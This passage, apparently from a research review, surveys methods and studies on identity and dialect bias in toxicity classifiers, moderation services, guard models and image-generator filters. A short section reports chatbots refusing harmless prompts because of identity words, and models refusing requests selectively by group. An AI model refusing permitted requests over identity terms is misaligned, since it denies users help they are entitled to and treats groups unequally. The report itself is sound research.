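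Koh and colleagues split the training groups by mention of Black identity because harmless comments about Black people had the highest false positive rate. The resulting models did slightly better on comments about Black people but worse on some other groups, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people. So at least part of the error moved to groups that the training had not singled out. Using all 512 combinations of label and identities as training groups gave about the same result as the other group DRO models.

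Some of the remaining gap may arise because annotators disagree more about comments on some groups, which would limit the accuracy any model could reach. Koh and colleagues could not check this by training a separate model for each identity, because comments about Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data. The smallest test group, toxic comments about other religions, has 520 comments, so its error rate could be off by about four percentage points either way.

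### Simple balancing

Group DRO needs an extra setting and careful tuning. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether much simpler methods would do as well. They trained BERT on the WILDS comments, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and repeating each one five times. They divided the training comments into four groups by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of the eight identities.

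| Method | Identity labels used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 61.3% |
| Discarding comments to balance toxic and harmless | No | 51.2% |
| Reweighting to balance toxic and harmless | No | 67.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.8% |
| Discarding comments to balance the four groups | Yes | 71.8% |
| Reweighting to balance the four groups | Yes | 72.0% |
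| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second model on data in which the examples the first one got wrong appear several times. The idea is that a briefly trained model relies on shortcuts, so the examples it gets wrong are the ones where the shortcuts fail.

The three methods that used identity labels did not differ significantly on this dataset. Discarding comments to balance the four groups worked surprisingly well. The smallest group has 12,731 comments, so balancing keeps about 51,000 of the 269,038, or 19%. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022), a theoretical paper, offers one possible explanation by proving that discarding data can help the worst group when extreme examples are common. Each extra example in a large group is another chance of an extreme one, which can pull the boundary between the classes towards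 the smaller group.

Balancing only the labels works less well, probably because a mention of an identity still predicts toxicity afterwards. In the original data, 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. Reweighting the data so that half of all comments are toxic raises these shares to about 61% and 40%, while balancing all four groups brings both to 50%. The remaining imbalance does not explain why discarding comments to balance the labels did much worse than reweighting them. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random discarding can leave out too many examples from rare groups.

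The way researchers chose the final model affected worst-group accuracy as much as the training method did. All the methods in the table used identity labels in the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues used average accuracy for these choices instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method. The best and worst methods were only about 11 points apart. An operator who can afford to label identities in only a few thousand comments should therefore probably use those comments to choose and test models.

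Idrissi and colleagues report worst-group accuracy without separate FPRs and FNRs, so a score of 72% could mean an FPR of 28% for one or more identities. Their balancing makes half of each group toxic, which tends to make a model flag more comments, toxic or not. The 2020 weighting kept the dataset's overall share of toxic comments unchanged.

*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) treats the eight identities as separate domains and favours changes to the model that help several of them at once. It beat the best original WILDS baseline by 4% on worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

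A different model may help more than a different training method. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports that for Jigsaw's new multilingual models, further trained on the Civil Comments data, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was a third to almost a half smaller than for DistilBERT with robust training. But the paper describes the worst score as the lowest of eight accuracies, one per identity. If each accuracy covers both toxic and harmless comments, many correct decisions on harmless comments can hide a high rate of missed abuse, and the comparison with DistilBERT's 16-group scores favors the new models.

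Researchers still use the benchmark. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) compares a new robust method with ordinary training and group DRO on the same 16 groups. Its models are not directly comparable with the BERT models because they use much simpler inputs, based on counts of short word sequences.

### Human edits and a new site

Balancing the groups in one platform's data does not prepare a classifier for data from another platform. According to the survey by Garg and colleagues, Razo and Kübler found that the source of the texts affected the quality of a toxicity dataset more than the sampling strategy did.

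One way to make a classifier less dependent on the source of its training data is to have people edit the posts. In counterfactually augmented data, an editor changes a post as little as possible so that its label flips, for example from sexist to harmless. These edits differ from the 2018 swaps, which changed the identity and kept the label. What the original and edited posts share can't explain their different labels, so a model trained on both should learn what makes a post abusive.

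Earlier studies had found that counterfactually augmented data improve performance on new datasets. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, looked at harmless posts that mention identities. The hate-speech data had 6,524 hateful and 5,767 harmless original texts, plus about 11,000 edited by expert annotators. The sexism data had 1,244 sexist and 1,610 harmless original texts, plus 912 that crowdworkers had edited to make them harmless. The comparison models trained only on original texts. The models trained on augmented data used edited texts for about half of the hate-speech data and a quarter of the sexism data.

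The test data came from other sources: posts containing identity or gendered terms, taken from two separate datasets, and HateCheck's handwritten cases. These are the results for BERT:

| Task and test data | FPR, original texts | FPR, with edited texts | FNR, original texts | FNR, with edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, posts with gendered terms | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
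| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

The edited texts helped the models catch more abuse in all four tests, but also raised false positives in three. On the sexism posts, the false positive rate more than doubled, adding about 220 wrong flags among 1,046 harmless posts. The model also caught about 365 more of the 1,178 sexist posts. F1, the usual summary score, rose, but a site that removes posts automatically might reasonably consider the model worse because of the extra wrong flags.

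On the HateCheck cases about women, the false positive and false negative rates add up to 89% before the change and 90% after it. That model hardly improved at telling sexism from harmless text, and mostly flagged more cases.

Sen and colleagues attribute the false positives partly to edits that change the identity word. Suppose an editor turns "Women can't drive" into "Some people can't drive". The model may learn that the word "women" makes a sentence sexist, because nothing else distinguishes the two sentences. Changing "can't" to "can" would help it learn something more useful. Models trained only on edits to identity or gendered words had the highest FPRs on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing different kinds of edits lowered the FPR without lowering F1.

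The one clear success fits this explanation. About 55% of the hate-speech edits changed words that express emotion, and the resulting model correctly classified HateCheck sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as non-hateful. But on real posts with identity terms, the same training raised the FPR from 36% to 43%. Anyone testing only on HateCheck would have wrongly concluded that the method reduces false positives on identity mentions.

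The two sets of real posts include only posts with identity or gendered terms, so it is unclear whether the FPR rose more for these than for others. The rise could come from more flagging overall, a stronger effect of identity terms, or both.

### When equal error rates carry over

Even a classifier with equal error rates on one site may lose them on another. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out conditions under which the gap stays the same. For error rates, the condition is

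P(text | label, group, old site) = P(text | label, group, new site)

Harmless posts about a given group must look the same on both sites, and so must abusive ones. If they do, the group's FPR and FNR do not depend on how many posts are about the group or how many of those are abusive.

An invented example shows how easily the condition fails. A classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless news comments about gay people and 25% of harmless posts in which gay people talk about their own lives. On a news site where the two kinds are equally common, the FPR for harmless posts about gay people is 15%. On a social network where nine in ten of these posts are personal, it is 23%. If the FPR for other posts is 5% on both sites, the gap is 10 percentage points on the news site and 18 on the social network, even though the model is the same.

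Schrouff and colleagues found that the problem was severe in medical data. For a model that recognises skin conditions, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on patients in the United States and 12.86 on patients in Colombia. Separate tests showed that the two datasets differed in the mix of patients, in the conditions that similar patients had, and in the images of similar patients with the same condition.

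The same checks would work on posts if a labelled sample from the new site were available. If only the mix of groups has changed, each group's error rate should stay the same. But if the new site's annotators apply a stricter definition of abuse, the labels for the same text have changed, and rebalancing the old data will not correct that.

Swapping identity terms aims to produce a classifier whose score does not depend on the identity. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) worked out when such a classifier should also perform well on new data. They assume that the link between identity and label can vary from one dataset to another, while the causal relations between text, identity and label stay the same, as does the overall share of each label. Under further conditions, among classifiers that ignore the identity, the one that performs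 best on the training data also performs best on the new data.

When readers assign labels after reading a text, one of these conditions is that the link is "purely spurious", meaning that the rest of the text gives no further information about the label once the identity and the parts of the text it doesn't affect are known. "That's so gay" breaks this condition, so ignoring "gay" would lose useful information on every site.

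Veitch and colleagues also show that the right training penalty depends on where the link comes from:

- If the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer picks a star rating and then writes the review, scores should be distributed alike for each identity among texts with the same label.
- If readers judge a finished text, and the link comes only from how the examples were selected, the same penalty is right, provided that the link is purely spurious.
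- If readers judge a finished text, and some outside factor affects both the identity and the label, scores should be distributed alike for each identity over all texts together.

Toxicity labels come from readers, and many datasets come from keyword searches, so the second case probably fits best. Its penalty resembles MinDiff's but compares scores among abusive posts as well as among harmless ones. None of the three cases describes annotators who react to the identity term itself. Their prejudice links the identity to the label through the text they read, so the link is not spurious with respect to the labels.

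Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews and on pairs of sentences, with an uncorrected BERT for comparison. In one test, they trained BERT to predict whether readers found a review helpful, using data in which sentiment and helpfulness were linked in one direction. When the link was strongly reversed in the test data, the uncorrected model did worse than chance. The matching penalty made accuracy much steadier across the test sets but lowered it somewhat on data like the training set. In another test, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped words than no penalty at all. They did not test toxicity data, so their results give a reason to choose one penalty over another but no evidence about false positives on a new site.

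### Methods without a term list

In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce unintended bias without a list of identity terms by training the model to rely less on any word in isolation.

BERT builds its representation of each word by combining information from all the words in the text. Attention weights determine how much each one contributes. If the weights for "girl" fall almost entirely on "girl", the model is treating the word much the same in every sentence. Attanasio and colleagues measure how widely word i spreads its attention by the entropy of its weights:

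Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that word i gives to word j. If all the weight is on one word, the entropy is zero, and it is highest when the weight is spread evenly. Training then minimises

Loss = L − α Σ H

where L is the ordinary loss, and the sum adds up the average entropy in each of the model's layers. The larger α is, the more the model gains by drawing on the whole sentence.

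They first tested the method on detecting misogyny in English, with 4,000 training tweets, 1,000 test tweets and 1,464 template sentences that used twelve different terms for women. For comparison, they trained BERT without correction and with the word-importance penalty from Kennedy's team. They then trained BERT with the penalty again after removing "woman" and "women" from its list of 24 terms, the only two that appeared in the templates.

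| Method | Subgroup AUC, templates | BPSN AUC, templates | F1, misogynous tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.666 | 70.2 |
| Word-importance penalty | 0.781 | 0.766 | 60.5 |
| The same, two terms removed | 0.686 | 0.674 | 43.7 |
| Attention entropy | 0.801 | 0.752 | 70.8 |

With two words missing from the list, the penalty lost almost all its benefit on the templates, but its results varied greatly between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The entropy method needed no list, did about as well as the penalty with its full list, and did not reduce detection on real tweets.

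The published F1 scores allow a rough estimate of the error rates at the models' actual thresholds. On the English templates, the false positive rate stayed at about 56% or 57%, while the false negative rate fell from about 25% to 14%. On the real tweets, the false positive rate fell from about 37% to 34%. Attanasio and colleagues report a larger average improvement, with a "false negative rate" 15% lower than that of the two comparison models. They reverse the definitions of the two errors, so this figure appears to refer to harmless texts that the models wrongly flagged.

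Results on the other two datasets are less encouraging. On Italian misogyny, every version of BERT had a subgroup AUC below 0.5, so the models ranked the template sentences slightly worse than chance. The entropy method raised the AUC only from 0.473 to 0.486. The third dataset had 5,082 English training tweets, 88% of them labelled hateful, and its template test was written by Dixon's team. The entropy method raised the BPSN AUC from 0.671 to 0.713, but its F1 scores are close to those of a model that flags everything, and they imply an FPR above 90% on the templates, far higher than the uncorrected model's. The method improved the ranking of the sentences but left the threshold too low to be useful.

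Attanasio and colleagues also reran the weighting method of Zhang's team. Its F1 scores suggest that it flagged nearly every tweet in all three test sets. Poor settings could explain this, but a method that worked on long Wikipedia comments may not work on a few thousand tweets.

Attention entropy can also help developers find problem words. In the uncorrected English model, the words with the narrowest attention included "girls", but also "shut", "stupid" and "trying". A list of identity terms would have missed the last three. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) also separated identity terms from other misleading words that hate-speech models rely on too heavily, using English data from four platforms. The two kinds needed different treatment. Masking was a strong method for fairness, but they found it hard to make models robust by treating misleading words or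 by using general-purpose corrections. A developer who masks identity terms may therefore treat groups more evenly without making the classifier work better on another platform.

A post can also reveal something about its author without naming any group. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier without bias correction on English tweets labeled for hate speech and for the author's race. They made hateful tweets four times as common as harmless ones among white authors and reversed the ratio for nonwhite authors, keeping the dataset balanced overall. The classifier then wrongly flagged 80.3% of harmless tweets by white authors and 1.8% of those by nonwhite authors. It missed 12.1% of hateful tweets by white authors and 49.4% of those by nonwhite authors. This bias matched the artificial sample and was the reverse of the usual one, so a skewed sample can create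 a large gap between author groups even without any identity terms for the model to learn.

Liu and colleagues weight each word so that the classifier can still predict the label but an adversary can't predict the author's group. They report significantly fairer results on three datasets, with slightly better overall performance. The method needs group labels for authors instead of a list of identity terms, and sites with anonymous users usually don't have those labels.

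## 2024 to 2026: dialect and identity errors in filters built on language models

Most of the classifiers discussed so far score posts on websites. By 2026, similar filters also checked what people typed into chatbots and image generators. Some operators give a general-purpose language model a written policy and ask whether a text breaks it. Chatbot developers often run a guard model, a language model trained for safety checks, on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Image generators can screen the user's text before generating an image. A false positive can therefore block a question or an image as well as a post.

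### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw is closing Perspective, the public classifier it had tried to correct with extra harmless examples. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the forum software company Discourse had already told users that its customers rely on an AI feature that takes each community's peculiarities into account.

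After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun bias tests on Perspective. Comparing its versions was already difficult. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool, and criticised Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers or a list of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to harmless and 232 moved the other way. False positives could therefore fall between two versions because the model became more lenient rather than less biased.

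Perspective's errors may outlast the tool itself, because in 29 of the papers researchers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data. If it wrongly flagged harmless AAE, the models had less AAE to learn from. Bias can also enter later, through reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for AAE texts than for White Mainstream English texts.

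### Older corrections in a new filter

Developers still use swapping and reweighting. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024), by a mostly Google team, combines the two to correct filters for language models. The team left three existing classifiers unchanged and trained a small model that takes their scores as input and produces its own.

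They first had a language model rewrite the training texts to name other groups. The model could also change related words, for example turning "My Muslim friend went to mosque" into "My Hindu friend went to temple". A second language model flagged possible asymmetric counterfactuals, which people then reviewed. The team removed only 43 of about 16,000 texts. One was a question about where to find "a cool straight bar", which could sound exclusionary although the original question about an LGBTQ+ bar did not.

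The team then trained a first version of the small model and measured its average scores for each group, separately for harmless and harmful texts. For the second version, they drew more training examples from the groups on which the first had done worst. This sampling depends on the errors of a trained model, whereas Zhang's 2020 weights came from the share of toxic labels in the data.

Sturman and colleagues measured success by the average counterfactual variance:

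ACV = (1/N) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ)

Cᵢ is the set of scores for texts that differ only in the group they name, and N is the number of such sets. For hate, the variance fell by 66%. Variance is in squared units, so the typical spread of scores within a set fell by about 42%. On the original test data, a summary measure of precision and detection fell by 1.8%.

The model did not simply become more lenient, although lower scores alone would also reduce the variance. In examples chosen by the team, the hate score for a question about advice for someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02, while the score for a request to draft a threat against Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94. However, the training and test texts came from the same two collections, the published results give no FPRs at a fixed threshold, and the work did not cover dialect.

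### Commercial services

Companies that sell moderation services disclose little about how they train them, so outsiders can only send texts and look at the scores. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five services this way between March and August 2024 in *Lost in Moderation*. The table shows the services' error rates on three collections of human-written texts: news-site comments from Civil Comments, posts from the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, and posts from Social Bias Frames, which contain more implicit abuse.

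| Service | Civil Comments, FPR | Civil Comments, FNR | HateXplain, FPR | HateXplain, FNR | Social Bias Frames, FPR | Social Bias Frames, FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
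| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

No service did well on all three collections. Google's service rarely missed abuse in the first two, but flagged more than half of the harmless texts in them. Perspective's false positive rate was 3.3% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had used as training data, but 42.3% on HateXplain.

Part of that difference comes from the tests. For Civil Comments, the team kept only comments on which all annotators agreed, and these are probably easier to classify. HateXplain labels hate speech, while Perspective scores rudeness in general, so a rude post that attacks no group can count as a false positive. The words that contributed most to Perspective's false positives on HateXplain included "loser" and "coward", but also "gay".

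To isolate the effect of identity terms, the team swapped them in Dixon's template sentences and in real posts. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores from all five services in both sets. "Gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than its majority counterpart, compared with 0.05 for the broader label. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased by this measure. Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than the corresponding terms for white people.

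Two of the researchers also read a sample of the false positives. Neutral sentences flagged only because of an identity term made up 6% of Perspective's false positives and 15% to 27% of those from the other four services. Perspective's lower share is consistent with Jigsaw's long effort to correct this error, although it does not show how often Perspective makes it. Slurs in harmless posts accounted for 23% of Perspective's false positives, the highest share among the five services. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7%, depending on the service.

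Perspective relied less on identity terms, but it still often missed abuse that avoids slurs. On a fourth collection, largely machine-written hate speech of this kind, it flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts and missed 75.4% of the toxic ones. The companies may have changed their models since 2024, so these rates may no longer apply.

### Guard models and chatbot refusals

Newer guard models still have trouble telling harmful uses of a word from harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current guard models, in eleven languages. The test cases included pairs that share a slur or swear word, such as an insult containing "queer" and a sentence about fighting for queer rights. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system's score for ranking harmful cases above harmless ones was lower than the accuracy of a single native-speaking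 annotator.

More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Sabadin and colleagues also found that the language a system handles worst can appear the most fairly treated if a test measures only false positives. A filter that recognises little in a language may flag little of it, whether harmless or abusive.

*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) also concluded that guard models are not good enough to use directly for detecting bias against demographic groups. It criticizes them more for missing abuse than for producing false positives.

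A chatbot can also act as its own filter by refusing to answer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that identity words alone could trigger refusals. Meta's open model Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of a set of harmless prompts. In response to a statement about Jewish heritage and identity, it declined to say anything that might seem discriminatory. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmful request about one group but fulfils the same request about another.

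Dialect and stated identity can change refusal rates in different directions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two open models and found more refusals when users said they were Black, but almost none when the instruction was in AAE.

### Dialect in image-generator filters

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) measured both kinds of error on matched texts. They started with 2,216 toxic prompts from a benchmark for image generators and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions, all in Standard American English. GPT-5.4 translated each prompt into AAE, Chicano English, Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, giving 23,080 dialect versions. As a check, a different model translated them back, and automatic scorers found almost no change in toxicity or meaning. No native speakers wrote or reviewed the prompts.

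The study tested three text filters: NSFW-T, an open classifier built on DistilBERT; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. The first row of the table shows each filter's rates for Standard American English, and the other rows show the change from those rates in percentage points. Detection is the share of toxic prompts that the filter flags.

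| Dialect | NSFW-T, FPR | NSFW-T, detection | LatentGuard, FPR | LatentGuard, detection | OpenAI, FPR | OpenAI, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| AAE | +16.8 | +16.5 | +4.3 | +15.1 | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| Chicano English | +28.2 | +4.5 | −1.0 | +7.9 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | +5.7 | +2.4 | +4.8 | +4.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
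| Indian English | +0.1 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | +1.6 | +2.7 | +4.4 | 0.0 | −4.6 |

NSFW-T's false positive rate rose from 15.6% to 32.4% on prompts in African American English (AAE). The toxicity score of one harmless prompt, which described an unmade bed with a laptop on it, rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when the prompt was translated into AAE. The share of toxic AAE prompts that the filter detected rose by almost the same amount as the false positive rate, so the dialect itself seems to raise the toxicity score. Most of the extra flags on Chicano English prompts were false positives.

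For prompts in African American English, LatentGuard's detection rate for toxic prompts rose from 37% to 52%, and its false positive rate rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. The problem is the rise in false positives, because flagging a toxic prompt is correct, although Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging.

OpenAI's service made the opposite error, missing most toxic prompts while almost never flagging a harmless one in any dialect. It caught 26.9% of the toxic AAE prompts and 25.4% of the Jamaican ones, compared with 30.0% of those in Standard American English. A test of false positives alone would have found no disparity. The harmless prompts describe photographs and probably contain few of the reclaimed slurs and swear words that trigger false positives on social media, so the low false positive rate may not carry over to real AAE posts.

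### Dialect or unfamiliar text

A filter might simply handle unfamiliar text badly. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts. They measured how far each dialect translation had moved from the original in the representation of CLIP, a model that links text and images, and added errors until the misspelled version had moved equally far. They then subtracted the effect of the typing errors from the effect of the dialect:

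bias gap = change with dialect − change with typing errors

For NSFW-T, typing errors changed the FPR by less than half a point. The gap between the dialect and typing-error changes was therefore almost as large as the dialect change itself, at 16.8 points for AAE and 28.3 for Chicano English. Typing errors also made the filter miss more toxic prompts, while AAE made it catch more, so the filter's unfamiliarity with the text does not explain these results.

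The unfamiliarity of the text explains more of the errors in the other two filters. LatentGuard's FPR on AAE rose by 4.3 points, but typing errors alone raised it by 3.1. OpenAI's detection fell by 3.1 points for AAE and 4.6 for Jamaican English, compared with 1.2 and 2.8 for the matching typing errors. Typing errors are an imperfect control because they damage spelling, while a dialect changes words and grammar, so two texts equally far from the original can be unfamiliar in different ways.

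The study also tested two safeguards that act inside the image generator. PromptGuard adds a learned safety signal to the representation of the prompt, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers the picture away from harmful content as it forms. The researchers counted a harmless picture as over-censored if the safeguard made it match the prompt much less closely. By this measure, PromptGuard over-censored 20% of pictures from standard prompts and 44% from AAE prompts. The measure cannot distinguish censorship from a general loss of picture quality.

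With Safe Latent Diffusion, the figure was below 1% for every dialect, but this safeguard removed much less harmful content. For dialect prompts that produced toxic pictures without protection, one image classifier still judged 78% to 88% of the pictures toxic with Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 1% to 9% with PromptGuard. Safe Latent Diffusion may treat dialects evenly partly because it intervenes so little.

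### Adding dialect to the training data

Kim and colleagues also retrained a DistilBERT filter on different mixtures of their prompts, keeping the total number of prompts constant. They put all versions of a prompt in either the training data or the test data, so the filter was never tested on a translation of a prompt it had been trained on. The table shows the average gap between each dialect's FPR and the FPR for Standard American English, over ten runs.

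| Share of standard prompts in training | Ordinary training | Equal groups in each batch | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 points | not tested | not tested |
| 99.5% | 5.24 points | 3.00 points | 2.93 points |
| 99.0% | 0.12 points | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |
| One-sixth | 0.00 points | not tested | not tested |

Group DRO, which focuses training on the group the model handles worst, did hardly better than drawing equal numbers of examples from each dialect and label in every batch. The differences at 99.5% are also much smaller than the variation between runs. As in the earlier tests on Civil Comments, simple balancing seems to give most of the benefit of the more complicated method.

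Very little dialect text was needed. The training set works out to about 4,150 prompts, so a 1% share is about 40 across all five dialects. Detection was practically the same in every dialect, so the smaller FPR gap did not come with more missed abuse for dialect speakers.

The result is promising, but the test was easy. All the harmless prompts came from photo captions and all the toxic ones from a benchmark, and the same model translated both. A classifier can learn to tell those two sources apart, which would explain the almost 100% accuracy. On a social network, harmless and abusive AAE posts can share most of their words. The study did not test the retrained filter on prompts from other sources or on text written by AAE speakers.

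### Telling a model the dialect

Developers who give a language model a policy can also tell it which dialect it is reading, much as Sap's team did with human annotators. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested such labels on three models, using 2,019 AAE tweets and crowdworkers' Standard American English versions of them. The models rated each text from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and rudeness. These ratings measure stereotypes about a way of speaking rather than toxicity, though rudeness is close to it.

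The study summarised the gap for each trait as

d = average of (standard score − AAE score) / standard deviation of those differences

A value of 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated each tweet alone, they generally scored the standard version higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, mostly with small or medium gaps. The gaps usually grew when a model saw both versions side by side, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This could matter to a site that asks a model to rank posts for review instead of judging each one separately.

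Naming the dialect increased bias in the side-by-side test, most clearly for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. When tweets appeared alone, however, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B were less biased with the label. The comparison with human priming is imperfect because human annotators had read that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority group uses them, while the models received only the name of the dialect.

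A prompt asking the models to rate both dialects fairly was closer to those instructions. It reduced the bias in the side-by-side test and for several traits when tweets appeared alone, but the results varied with the prompt's wording and from run to run.

The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to treat matched tweets equally when it saw them separately, a method descended from counterfactual logit pairing. When the model then rated tweets alone, the gap narrowed for about half of the traits and widened for others. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight, although most of these changes were smaller, so the training did not reliably carry over to comparisons.

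### Steering a model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal calculations while it runs, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used it on six open models to counter their preference for Standard American English. The researchers fed a model matched texts in both dialects and averaged the difference between its internal states. This gave them a direction v, pointing from standard English towards AAE, for each layer of the model. They then changed the internal state h in four layers:

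h′ = h + βwv

Here β sets the overall strength and w is the layer's share of it. To choose the layers, the researchers disrupted the model's processing of AAE features and checked where restoring the original state best recovered a preference for AAE continuations. The method applies the same adjustment to every text, so it needs no dialect estimator once the direction is known.

In the main test of word choice, each model saw the beginning of an AAE tweet and chose between an AAE and a standard English continuation. Steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with about 6 to 12 for fine-tuning on continuations in the matching dialect. Prompting and a method that gives the context more influence on the next word were also weaker than steering. The models' choices after standard English changed by at most about three points.

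The study's sentiment test is more relevant to filters than the models' greater willingness to write AAE, because it required the models to classify text, as a filter does. Before steering, the models gave the AAE and standard versions of a tweet the same sentiment label 51% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. Steering raised this by 4 to 14 percentage points, and fine-tuning raised it by at most 5. After steering, 14% to 37% of the pairs still received different labels, and the test did not measure whether the matching labels were correct.
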